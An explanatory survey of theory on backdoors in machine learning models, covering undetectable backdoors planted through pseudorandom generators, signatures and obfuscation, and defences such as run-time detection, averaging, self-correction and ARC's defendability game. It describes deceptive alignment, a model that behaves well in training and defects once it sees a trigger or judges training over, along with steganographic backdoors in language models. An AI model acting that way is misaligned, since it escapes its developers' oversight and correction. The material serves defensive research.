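# Mechanistic anomaly detection and heuristic explanations as responses to obfuscated backdoors

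## Why the absence of a backdoor cannot be certified, and what can be asked instead

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a change that makes the model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost the same on all others. Someone who tampers with a face-recognition network could make it admit anyone who wears a particular pair of glasses, while leaving its accuracy on ordinary photographs intact. A buyer who tests the network on a few thousand photographs will see nothing wrong, since none of them is likely to show the glasses. The worry has grown because a handful of laboratories now train the large models that everyone else uses.

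Static detection means using only a model's code or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to decide whether it has a backdoor. Run-time detection means deciding whether a particular input is a trigger for the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, calls this dynamic detection. A buyer would much prefer static detection, because they could inspect a model once and then trust it for years. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, static detection is impossible in general.

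### Deceptive alignment as a kind of backdoor

Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, care about backdoors because of deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it reasons that doing so will let it act otherwise later. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Such a model would perform well as long as its inputs looked like training, and would defect once it saw a clue that training was over, such as a news story from after its training data ends. Tests that resemble training would not distinguish it from a model that behaves well everywhere.

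ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one. The clue that prompts the model to defect corresponds to the trigger, and a model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the original, unmodified model. The analogy lets researchers be more precise because they can define a backdoor in a line of mathematics, whereas ARC finds a model's reasoning about its own situation hard to formalise.

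ARC concedes a weakness in the comparison between backdoors and deceptive alignment. Deceptive alignment would arise from ordinary training rather than being planted, so the comparison has to treat the training process as an attacker. An attacker free to do anything always wins, and any restriction that gives the defender a chance may not hold in real training. In the formal game that ARC studies, for example, the trigger is chosen at random, while a deceptively aligned model would choose when to act by careful reasoning. The defender also has an advantage against deceptive alignment, because the developer of a suspect model usually has the training data and can watch the whole training run, which an attacker would be unlikely to allow.

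Impossibility theorems about backdoors show that no method can work for every model without using information about where the model came from. They are not forecasts about trained networks. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce a cryptographically scrambled program, but considers it much more plausible that a trained network is scrambled in some looser sense, because people can read so little of such networks' inner workings.

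### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it computes the same thing but is hard to understand. Obfuscation by hand has a poor record. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, mention a 2021 contest for such methods in which attackers broke all 97 entries before it closed. Cryptographers wanted a definition precise enough to support proofs.

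The one that survived is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that takes a circuit, meaning a program written out as a network of logic gates, and returns another circuit. The new circuit must agree with the old one on every input. In addition, take any two circuits A and B that have the same size, the same input and output lengths, and the same output on every input. Then no efficient algorithm may be able to tell the obfuscated form of A from the obfuscated form of B. In exact terms, for every polynomial-time algorithm D and every constant k,

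|Pr[D(iO(A)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(B)) = 1]| ≤ 1/λᵏ

once λ is large enough, where λ is the security parameter, a number that the user raises to get more security. Cryptographers call a gap that shrinks this fast negligible. The bound holds even if D has the original A and B in front of it.

Jain and colleagues illustrate the idea with the polynomial (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶, which can also be computed from its expansion into eight terms, beginning with 32x¹⁵y. If the shorter circuit is padded to the size of the longer one and both are obfuscated, nobody can tell which formula the programmer used. iO promises only to hide the choice between equivalent programs.

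Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) guarantees nothing about two circuits that differ on even a single input. A clean program and its backdoored version do differ, so showing that iO hides a backdoor requires a further argument. iO also doesn't guarantee that the scrambled code reveals no more than a sealed box with the same inputs and outputs would. That stronger property is called virtual black-box obfuscation, and Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method achieves it for general circuits, as *Lower Bounds on Obfuscation from All-or-Nothing* recounts. Obfuscation can also make circuits larger. Lu, Mazor and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that an efficient and secure obfuscator for circuits with several output bits must sometimes add on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates, unless the large class of search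 problems known as NP turns out to be easy.

Whether iO exists depends on assumptions about what computers cannot do quickly. The first general candidate, from 2013, relied on an assumption that later attacks refuted. Jain and colleagues built theirs on three assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes: that a certain kind of noisy linear equation is hard to solve, that very simple pseudorandom generators exist, and that a particular problem in groups built from elliptic curves is hard. A quantum computer would break this construction in polynomial time. The construction is also unusable on real software. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) still describes backdoors built on iO as "far from practical".

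### The hidden-string example

Defeating static detection does not take anything as heavy as iO. A pseudorandom generator is enough. This is an efficient function G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Let G turn n bits into 2n bits. Let h be some ordinary function that takes n bits and returns one, a crude spam filter perhaps. Store a string y of 2n bits in the program and let the program compute

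P(x) = h(x) XOR C(x), where C(x) = 1 if G(x) = y, and C(x) = 0 otherwise.

The XOR flips the answer of h whenever C(x) is 1, so P agrees with h except on inputs that G maps to y. The code is not scrambled, so a reader can see h, G, the comparison and the string y.

An honest supplier picks y at random among the 2²ⁿ strings of that length. G has only 2ⁿ possible inputs and so at most 2ⁿ possible outputs, so the probability that y is one of them is at most 2ⁿ/2²ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ. If y is not an output of G, the comparison never succeeds and P is simply h. For n = 128, the chance that any trigger exists is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

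A dishonest supplier picks a random seed s and stores y = G(s). Then C(s) = 1, so the program gives the wrong answer on s, and the supplier knows that s is a trigger. Almost no other input is a trigger, because if seeds often shared an output, G could be distinguished from a random source by its repeated outputs. Testing will not find s. With n = 128, a tester who had tried a billion random inputs per second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it.

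Suppose an efficient certifier V reads the code of P and either certifies it or does not. Let a be the probability that V certifies the program when y is random, and b the probability that V certifies it when y = G(s). We can use V to build an efficient test of G. The test takes a 2n-bit string of unknown origin, stores it in the program as y, runs V on the code, and guesses "random" if V certifies the program and "generated" otherwise. It distinguishes random strings from outputs of G with advantage |a − b|, which must be negligible because G is a pseudorandom generator. A sound certifier does not certify programs with a backdoor, so b is zero or close to it. Then a is also close to zero, and V certifies almost none of the clean programs in this family.

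A spam filter has no reason to compare anything with an unexplained 256-bit string, but a customer could not enforce a ban on filters that do, because iO hides the comparison. If y is random and h is padded with idle gates until it is as large as P, then P and the padded h almost certainly compute the same function, so their obfuscated forms are indistinguishable. The obfuscated P with a random y is also indistinguishable from the obfuscated P with y = G(s), because a method that separated them would break G. The obfuscated backdoored program is therefore indistinguishable from an obfuscated, padded h, which contains no comparison to ban. The customer could still refuse any program that nobody can read, but that policy would exclude nearly every neural network in use.

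A weaker hardness result needs no cryptography. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, a short proof on an unsigned web page, turns a logical formula into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable gets four units whose combined output reaches its maximum of 1 only when the variable's input is exactly +1 or −1. Each clause of the formula subtracts from the total when all three of its terms are false. With n variables, the output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so deciding whether a network can ever produce a given bad output is NP-hard. Hard networks could still be rare under this result, but typical members of the hidden-string family are hard, and a supplier can produce thousands of them, each with its own trigger. Published constructions put backdoors with similar guarantees into neural networks, including the transformers and convolutional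 networks in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) and a class of deep networks for which Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even unlimited computing time hardly helps someone inspecting the weights.

### The same program at run time

Instead of seeking a certificate, the customer can run P with a monitor that reads the value of C(x) on every run. The value is 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 when somebody submits s, in which case the monitor can block the output. The monitor checks only one extra bit per run, and it works even if the customer does not know s or whether any such s exists. It raises no alarm on a clean program (apart from the 2⁻¹²⁸ case), so the customer can use programs that a sound certifier would have had to refuse.

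A certifier has to rule out all 2¹²⁸ possible inputs as triggers, but a monitor has to judge only the input it receives, because the attacker must submit the trigger to use the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, chose to study run-time detection largely because undetectable backdoors exist if the defender must judge a model without any particular input. They note that catching triggers as they arrive is enough where the attacker gets only one opportunity to modify the model. Run-time detection does not help a defender who cannot stop the output in time or who does not control the machine on which the model runs.

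The example makes detection unusually easy, because C(x) has its own wire and the monitor knows which wire to read. An attacker could obfuscate the program so that no such wire exists, but the defender could still train a second spam filter, run it on s, and notice that the two disagree. To hide the backdoor's activation while it happens, the attacker also needs a function whose correct answer at the trigger nobody can predict. Christiano and colleagues assume iO and a one-way function (one that is easy to compute and hard to invert) and build a backdoored circuit that meets both requirements. An efficient defender who holds the trigger does only negligibly better than guessing on this circuit.

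Run-time detection can therefore fail too, though the known proof requires much stronger tools than a pseudorandom generator. More natural examples are hard to find. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC looked for a function that can output 1 by two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart on a given input, but found none. The nearest candidate was a simple test for prime numbers that a few composite numbers also pass, but better tests can distinguish those composites from primes.

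### Questions that remain open to a defender

Although a defender cannot certify that a model has no backdoor, they can still ask whether a given input is a trigger, and most of ARC's work on backdoors starts from this question. The hidden-string monitor answers it by reading one labelled wire. A trained network has no labels, so the defender needs some other explanation of what normally produces the model's outputs, and a way to detect when that explanation does not cover a particular output.

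A defender can also ask for an estimate of how often the model will fail, instead of a proof that it has no backdoor. Suppose that honest and dishonest suppliers of the hidden-string program are equally common and that inputs are random. Then the chance of failure on the next input is about ½ × 2⁻¹²⁸, which is a good estimate even though nobody can say whether a trigger exists. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a similar example, in which a function on N inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 at a single point. A reasonable estimate of the chance that it outputs 1 on a random input is 1/(2N), but random sampling would give an estimate of zero in both cases. ARC's *Competing with sampling* makes the general point that sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare.

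Such an estimate is only as good as its assumptions about where the function and the inputs came from. ARC points out that treating the function as a random draw can give a badly wrong answer if a training process selected it. Someone who holds s will not submit inputs at random either, and ARC raises the case of an AI system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle it expects people to solve one day. The danger would look negligible when averaged over any distribution a tester could write down in advance.

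The owner of P may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. The owner can collect P's answers on random inputs, which will practically never include s, and train a new model on them. If h is simple enough to learn from examples, the new model will imitate h and contain no comparison with y. The owner will not learn whether P had a backdoor, but will have little need to know. This method fails when h is too complicated to relearn, which is a serious restriction for large language models.

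Finally, the defender can ask what the training process revealed. In the hidden-string example, a record of how the supplier chose y settles the question because it shows either a seed or an honest random draw. Similarly, a defender with the secret key used to build the scrambled circuit of Christiano and colleagues could easily recognise the trigger. They suggest that access to the whole training process might serve the same purpose for a deceptively aligned model. But a training run leaves behind data and billions of small weight updates, and nobody has shown that these contain anything as useful as a seed.

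## Backdoors hidden by cryptography, and defences that do not need to find them

For years, some researchers published ways to plant hidden backdoors, others published ways to detect them, and someone soon planted one that the detectors missed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) replaced this contest with definitions and proofs. In their running example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans, and the bank checks the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. The firm plans to tell applicants, for a fee, which of the last digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan.

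They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second takes the key and any input x, and finds an input x′ close to x for which the classifier gives the opposite answer. Whoever holds the key can therefore find a trigger near every input, rather than relying on a single trigger like the pair of glasses in the face-recognition example. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting classifier from one produced by the honest training procedure. How much this protects the attacker depends on what the distinguishing algorithm is allowed to examine.

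### A defender who can only query

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a defender who can submit inputs and see the answers, but cannot look at the code, is unable to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant such a backdoor in any kind of classifier, however it was trained, if one-way functions exist, which is among the mildest assumptions in cryptography. The result is this general because the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify.

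Without the key, no efficient procedure, including querying the classifier, can find a single input on which the original and backdoored versions disagree, even with access to the code. Seeing many of the triggers used by the firm's customers does not let someone make a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

The bank is better off if it can read the code. The attacker in this theorem does nothing to hide the signature check, so an engineer might find it and attach a monitor, as in the hidden-string example. The theorem rules out detecting the backdoor through testing, however clever, but not through inspection or run-time monitoring.

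Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a bank can fail to remove a backdoor it cannot find by training the model further on its own data. An attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size, one layer deeper, that computes the same function and has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent adjusts weights in proportion to the gradient, so it leaves this network's weights unchanged. The bank would presumably notice this, but it would still have the backdoor.

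### A defender who holds the weights

White-box undetectability is a much stronger property, because the defender now has the architecture, the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two families of network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator instead of training. The first family uses random Fourier features, which means its hidden units compute cosines. Its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, an assumption also used in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The second family uses ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Its proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can detect a certain sparse pattern planted in random data.

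The firm can run the bank's prescribed algorithm on the bank's data without changing either, and tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Even if the firm later hands over those numbers, the bank cannot tell that they were tampered with.

This is a problem for work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Suppose a training method provably produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. A white-box undetectable backdoor for that method would yield a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example nearby, and no efficient test could tell the two classifiers apart. A customer could therefore never certify that a delivered classifier is robust by examining it.

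The networks in these theorems differ greatly from those in commercial use. Quanta Magazine (2023) reported that the focus on relatively simple models was a trade-off for mathematical rigour, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. Developers normally start from random weights and train all the layers, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive that training. Bogdanov and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, have since extended white-box results from a single hidden layer to deep networks.

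The bank still has some options against the cosine networks. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm used them. Producing this proof takes the firm considerably more work than the training, and the bank has to know which algorithm to insist on, which it may not if it hired the firm for its expertise. The bank can also learn from an attack, because anyone who has seen a single input with the backdoor activated can activate it on any other. The proof of undetectability applies only to a defender who has never seen a trigger, so it does not protect the firm once its customers start using the service.

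An attacker would like a backdoor that survives inspection and that nobody can copy. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one exists for natural training procedures, and warned that the guarantee of iO is too weak to settle the question by itself. Kalavasis and colleagues built one for obfuscated networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). In their setting, an honest firm trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before release. A dishonest firm also releases an obfuscated network, and a customer who holds all the weights cannot efficiently tell which firm supplied them. The result assumes that honest firms obfuscate. Some might, to protect trade secrets, but the theorem would not cover a bank that accepted only networks in their original form. The paper also extends the attack to language models. Text has no low-order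 digits to alter unnoticed, so the attacker uses techniques from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material.

Obfuscation thus makes reading the weights useless for detecting a backdoor, whatever the training method. The earlier white-box theorems showed this for only two methods. But all these results also restrict the attacker. A backdoored classifier that performed badly would fail the bank's first accuracy test, so an undetectable backdoor has to be in a model whose answers are about as good as an honest model's on nearly all inputs. The bank can still use those answers, even though it can't learn from them whether a backdoor exists.

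### Averaging over nearby inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a run-time defence that does this. The bank makes a few copies of the application x, adds random noise to each, evaluates the suspect model h on them, and reports the average output instead of h(x). They work with models whose output is a number between −1 and 1, because a yes-or-no answer has to change abruptly somewhere, and inputs close to that change always have neighbours with the opposite answer.

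Suppose x and its trigger x′ are a distance r apart and the noise has a typical size σ in each direction. If r is much smaller than σ, the two clouds of noisy copies overlap almost entirely, so the two averages use mostly the same values of h. For Gaussian noise, the averages differ by at most about 0.8 × r/σ. If σ is ten times r, the difference is at most 0.08, so the trigger cannot move the output from near −1 to near 1. This bound holds for every function h with outputs between −1 and 1, including one designed maliciously. The bank applies the same procedure to every application and does not have to decide whether any of them is a trigger.

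Robustness to small changes therefore requires no assumptions about the data, but accuracy requires two. The correct answer must vary slowly over distances of about σ, or averaging will blur it. The distribution of inputs must also be smooth, so that the noisy copies still resemble realistic applications, the only inputs on which the bank has checked h's accuracy. If these conditions hold only roughly, the bank can use held-out data to measure how much accuracy the averaged model has lost. The evaluation takes little computation, since the number of queries does not grow with the size of the problem.

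The weak point is the choice of σ, because the bank needs an upper bound on how far a trigger can lie from the original input. A firm that knows σ can use larger changes, if they still pass unnoticed. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that a slightly modified signature-based backdoor can survive noise much smaller than the change its trigger makes. Raising σ to match may blur the model so much that it becomes useless on honest inputs.

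A different attack defeats averaging at any realistic σ. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine that the American tax authority buys a model to screen tax filings for fraud. The supplier could sell evaders tiny changes that get their filings approved, such as another spelling of the street address, and averaging might stop that. But the supplier could also keep a secret list of favoured people and make the model approve every filing that resembles theirs. The model would then approve all the noisy copies of a favoured person's filing, so averaging would approve it too. If the list is short, this does not noticeably reduce the model's overall accuracy. The attack is consistent with the 2022 theorem, which guarantees similar answers for neighbouring inputs and a small error on average, but not a correct answer for any particular person.

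### Computing a clean answer from a suspect model

To answer a question about a favoured person's filing, the defender needs to query the model on other inputs. For some functions, the defender can compute the correct answer for any input from the correct answers for a few random inputs. Computer scientists call such functions random self-reducible, and in the 1980s they began using this property to correct unreliable programs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues recall a program for addition modulo n that gives wrong results on 15% of its inputs. A short wrapper replaces each sum with three randomised ones, repeats this several times and takes the most common result. The probability of error then falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, down to a minimum that is tiny when n is large.

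A linear function over a finite field shows the idea in its simplest form. Take arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7, and let the correct function be

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 5x₂.

The defender knows that f is linear but does not know the coefficients 3 and 5. There are 49 possible inputs. The attacker supplies a model g that agrees with f on 46 of them and is wrong at (2, 4), (1, 1) and (6, 0). At (2, 4) the correct value is 6 + 20 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 5, but g returns 0.

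To find f(2, 4), the defender picks a random point u and uses the identity f(2, 4) = f((2, 4) + u) − f(u), which holds for every linear function. Say u = (3, 6). Then (2, 4) + u is (5, 10), or (5, 3) modulo 7. Modulo 7, the model returns g(5, 3) = 15 + 15 = 30 ≡ 2 and g(3, 6) = 9 + 30 = 39 ≡ 4. The difference is 2 − 4 = −2, which is 5 modulo 7. The defender has found the correct value without querying the model at (2, 4).

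Some choices of u give a wrong result. For example, if u = (1, 1) and g returns 4 there instead of the correct 1, the defender computes g(3, 5) − g(1, 1) = 6 − 4 = 2. The point u is equally likely to be any of the 49 inputs, and so is (2, 4) + u, because adding a fixed point only shuffles the inputs. Each query therefore has a 3/49 probability of using a corrupted input. In this example, exactly 6 of the 49 choices of u give a wrong result. If the defender draws a fresh u fifteen times and takes the majority answer, the probability of a wrong result is below 0.0002.

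In general, if g is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, one attempt fails with probability at most 2ε. For ε below ¼, a majority vote over s independent attempts fails with probability at most exp(−2s(½ − 2ε)²). Knowing this when she chooses (2, 4) doesn't help the attacker, because she has to fix g before the defender draws u. To break the guarantee, she would need to corrupt about a quarter of inputs, and an ordinary accuracy test would then reveal the corruption.

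The trick must be modified when inputs are real numbers from a limited range, as they usually are in machine learning. If the inputs fill a ball, adding a random u to the input of interest, x\*, may give a point outside the ball, where the bank has no evidence that the model is accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two points on a line through x\*, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the ball. A linear function is determined along a line by its values at two points, so the defender can extrapolate to x\*. The defender repeats this and takes the median, so that a few corrupted values do no harm.

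Extrapolation magnifies small errors, especially in high dimensions. A random point in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 lies within distance r of the centre with probability rⁿ, so for n = 100, half of all points are more than 0.993 from the centre. If x\* is the centre, the two sampled points are typically about 1/n apart and about 1 away from x\*, so extrapolating to x\* multiplies an error in either value by about n.

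The table gives the four main results. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and s is a security parameter. The probability of failure is negligible in s.

| The correct answers are close to | Accuracy needed from the suspect model | What the defender obtains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| an affine function of n real inputs | error at most δ/(20n), except on a small fraction of inputs | error at most δ at every input | on the order of s queries, no labelled examples |
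| an affine function plus independent, harmless noise | error of about δ/n on most inputs | error of about δ/n^(1/10) at every input, with no systematic bias | queries and labelled examples |
| a polynomial of degree d in n real inputs | error at most δ/O(nd²)ᵈ, except on a fraction below 1/(20d) | error at most δ at every input | on the order of ds queries, no labelled examples |
| a Boolean function whose non-zero Fourier coefficients all have size at least τ | mean squared error of order τ² | a complete new model with mean squared error of order τ² | queries and labelled examples |

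For the first three rows, the defender's error is the distance from a canonical answer, which depends only on the true distribution of inputs and labels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a secure defence this way. Because labels in real data are noisy, the defender cannot guarantee the true label of every input, but can guarantee that the answer would have been practically the same whichever accurate model the attacker had supplied. An answer may still be wrong, but not because the attacker targeted that input.

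Correcting an affine function of n inputs takes no labelled examples, whereas learning one from scratch takes on the order of n. The number of queries the correction needs does not depend on n. But the suspect model must already be very accurate. With 100 inputs and a target error of 0.1, its error must be below 0.00005 on most inputs. For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 inputs, the factor (nd²)ᵈ is over 700 million before multiplying by the unknown constant. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a loss growing roughly like nᵈ is unavoidable in a closely related setting. The attacker can also place the result anywhere within the permitted error, unless the noise is harmless, in which case the defender uses labelled examples to estimate and subtract her bias.

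The Boolean result instead produces a whole clean model at once. Any function of n inputs that are each +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which products have substantial weights, then estimates those weights from her own labelled examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of products, so the attacker cannot influence the outcome. The functions covered include decision trees of depth at most log n. The standard algorithm for learning such functions from examples alone takes time that grows like n to the power log n, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. With an accurate suspect model to consult, the defender needs only polynomial time.

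These guarantees hold for every suspect function with the required accuracy, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The attacker's computing power and anything hidden in the weights make no difference, because the defender never reads the weights. The defender must take on trust that the inputs follow a known distribution (the uniform one in the theorems above) and that the correct answers lie close to a function of the right class. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models, and none of the results in the table covers anything close to a language model. Their setting also reverses the one that Christiano and colleagues chose, since here nature picks the function and the attacker picks the input.

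### An alarm or a right answer

A defender who receives a dangerous input can refuse it (run-time detection) or try to answer it correctly by other means (mitigation). Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, examine when a defender who can do one can also do the other. They assume an honest trainer, so the attacker exploits mistakes the model happens to make, not planted ones.

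In Gluch and Goldwasser's game, the trainer gives the attacker a model f, and the attacker studies it and submits an input. A detector succeeds if f is right on that input or the detector raises an alarm. A mitigator computes its own answer and succeeds if that answer is right or it raises an alarm. Both must rarely raise alarms on ordinary inputs. All parties run in polynomial time and learn about the task only by drawing labelled samples, and Gluch and Goldwasser count how many samples each party needs.

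For classification, where each input has one correct label, detection and mitigation are equivalent. Someone with a detector can build a mitigator that returns f's answer whenever the detector raises no alarm. Someone with a mitigator can build a detector that raises an alarm whenever the mitigator's answer differs from f's, because if the mitigator is right, f must be wrong. These conversions add hardly any computation or data.

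The comparison fails when a question has many acceptable answers, as most requests to a language model do. Two good models will usually word their responses differently, so a detector that flagged every difference would flag almost every request. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which no detector works. For every sample budget K, a trainer who uses K samples can defend by mitigation against attackers who draw far fewer than K, using only about √K more samples when the input arrives. With the same training budget, detection is impossible even if the detector may draw any number of samples polynomial in K and the attacker only a constant number.

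Each question has a level of difficulty, and every valid answer to a question of level k is also a question, of level at least roughly k + √k. Learning to answer questions of level k takes about k samples. An attacker can therefore feed a model f, trained on K samples, its own answers, and after about √K rounds she reaches a question that is too hard for it. She submits this question in encrypted form. Half of the questions in ordinary use are also encrypted, and the detector cannot distinguish the level of hers from that of an ordinary one. The mitigator can't either, but its extra samples let it answer questions of slightly higher levels than f can, and it computes a valid answer directly on the encrypted question without needing to know the level. If f is trained on a million samples, the mitigator needs on the order of a thousand more.

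The cryptography here prevents the defender from recognising a suspect input as dangerous, even though she holds it and can run the model on it as often as she likes. The 2022 theorems did not take that ability away. She can still compute a good answer of her own. The proof needs advanced cryptographic tools, namely encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and signatures that nobody can forge. Gluch and Goldwasser designed the task for the proof, so it gives little indication of how often mitigation is possible but detection is not in practice. They also point out that the trainer could collect the extra samples during training and keep them private, provided that the attacker never sees a model that has used them.

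Gluch and Goldwasser do not claim that the abilities are equivalent if the trainer is dishonest, even for classification. The comparison still carries over in the arithmetic modulo 7. The model returned 0 at (2, 4) and self-correction gave 5, so the defender can be almost certain that the attacker corrupted that input. If the labels were noisy, the same disagreement might be an ordinary model error, and the defender would have the better answer without knowing whether anyone had attacked her.

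## ARC's game: recognising a trigger when it arrives

The defender in the previous section could correct a suspect model because the right answers followed a rule of a known kind, such as a linear one. Christiano and colleagues ask more generally for which classes of functions a defender who has a model's complete description can tell whether a given input is a trigger. They call such a class defendable and define the term through a game between an attacker and a defender.

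### The rules

The players start from a class of functions, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves or all neural networks of a certain architecture. Every function takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. ARC does not think the limit of one output bit matters much, since one can read a model's output one bit at a time. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The game has five moves.

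1. The attacker picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger t at random from D.
3. The attacker looks at t and picks a backdoored function g from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f at t, and the probability that f and g disagree on a random input from D must be at most ε.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads the defender receives f and a fresh random input from D. On tails the defender receives g and t.
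5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins if it accepts on heads or rejects on tails. It also wins on tails if g does not satisfy the rules of move 3. A defender that guesses wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The defender receives a function h and an input x. The defender can read the full description of h, evaluate it anywhere, and draw more random inputs from D labelled by h. If the coin lands tails, those labels come from g, so the defender never sees an answer that is certain to be clean.

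The tolerance ε limits the probability that a random input from D triggers the backdoor, but not the number of triggers. If ε is one in a million, g could misbehave on billions of inputs, as long as their total probability under D is at most one in a million. ARC lets the attacker choose D and f because it did not want a defence to rely on assumptions about what a well-behaved model looks like.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

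If the attacker could also choose t, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, call either one the original, and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Only the attacker's label would then distinguish the backdoored function from the original.

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which no defender can win more than half the time, even with unlimited computing power. Each function in the class returns 1 on exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and 0 on all the others, and D is uniform. Suppose the attacker sees t before choosing f. The attacker can then choose f to have its 1 at t and g to have its 1 at another random place, so that the functions disagree on only those two inputs. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the defender receives a function with its 1 at a random place, together with an unrelated random input. A small adjustment for when the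 two places coincide makes the two cases match exactly.

In this example, the attacker has removed an oddity from f instead of adding one. The actual game prevents this because the attacker must commit to f before t is drawn at random, so t will almost certainly miss the one input where f returns 1. Then f(t) = 0, so g(t) must be 1. The defender can reject whenever h(x) = 1, and is wrong with probability only 2⁻ⁿ.

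Related work on self-correction by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues divides the choices differently. So does *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), which studies when a defender can protect an honestly trained model from hostile queries.

| Game | Who picks the distribution and the correct function | Who supplies the model | Who picks the dangerous input |
|---|---|---|---|
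| Christiano and colleagues | the attacker | the attacker | chance |
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | nature | the attacker | the attacker |
| Głuch and colleagues | the learning task | the defender | the attacker |

Głuch and colleagues call their definitions and ARC's "a priori incomparable", because each attacker has a power that the other lacks. To succeed, ARC's defender must work out what f would have answered at x, whereas Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require only an answer that does not depend on which accurate model the attacker supplied.

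### Defence with unlimited computing time

Whether a defender with unlimited time can win depends on how flexible the class is, and the standard measure of this is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s is produced by some function in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1, because none of them returns 1 on two inputs. ARC estimates that the VC dimension of a neural network class is roughly the number of parameters.

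Christiano and colleagues prove that a class of VC dimension d is defendable with confidence close to 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. The defender's best possible probability of winning lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless these bounds fall below ½, in which case the defender can still win half the time by guessing.

The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes d inputs that the class shatters and gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and the last one the rest. The original f has random labels on the d − 1 rare inputs. If t is one of these, the attacker flips its label to get g. The labels are still random after the flip, so a defender who receives a rare input can't tell whether its label was flipped. Rare inputs appear with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender wins only half of those rounds. If ε is 1/(d − 1), every input is rare and the defender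 can do no better than guess.

The lower limit comes from a defence that ARC calls distillation plus ensembling. A defender who knew f(x) could compare it with h(x), because the two agree on heads and differ on tails. So the defender tries to reconstruct f by distillation, which means training a new model on random inputs labelled by h. A small training sample will probably miss every input on which f and g disagree, in which case the new model learns only from f's labels.

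Suppose the class has VC dimension 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs. The probability that the sample contains any disagreement is at most 200,000 × 0.000001 = 0.2. If it contains none, a learning method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 predicts f at a random new input with an error rate of at most 100/200,000, or 1 in 2,000. Most of the defender's risk therefore comes from the chance, at most one in five, that the sample contains a disagreement.

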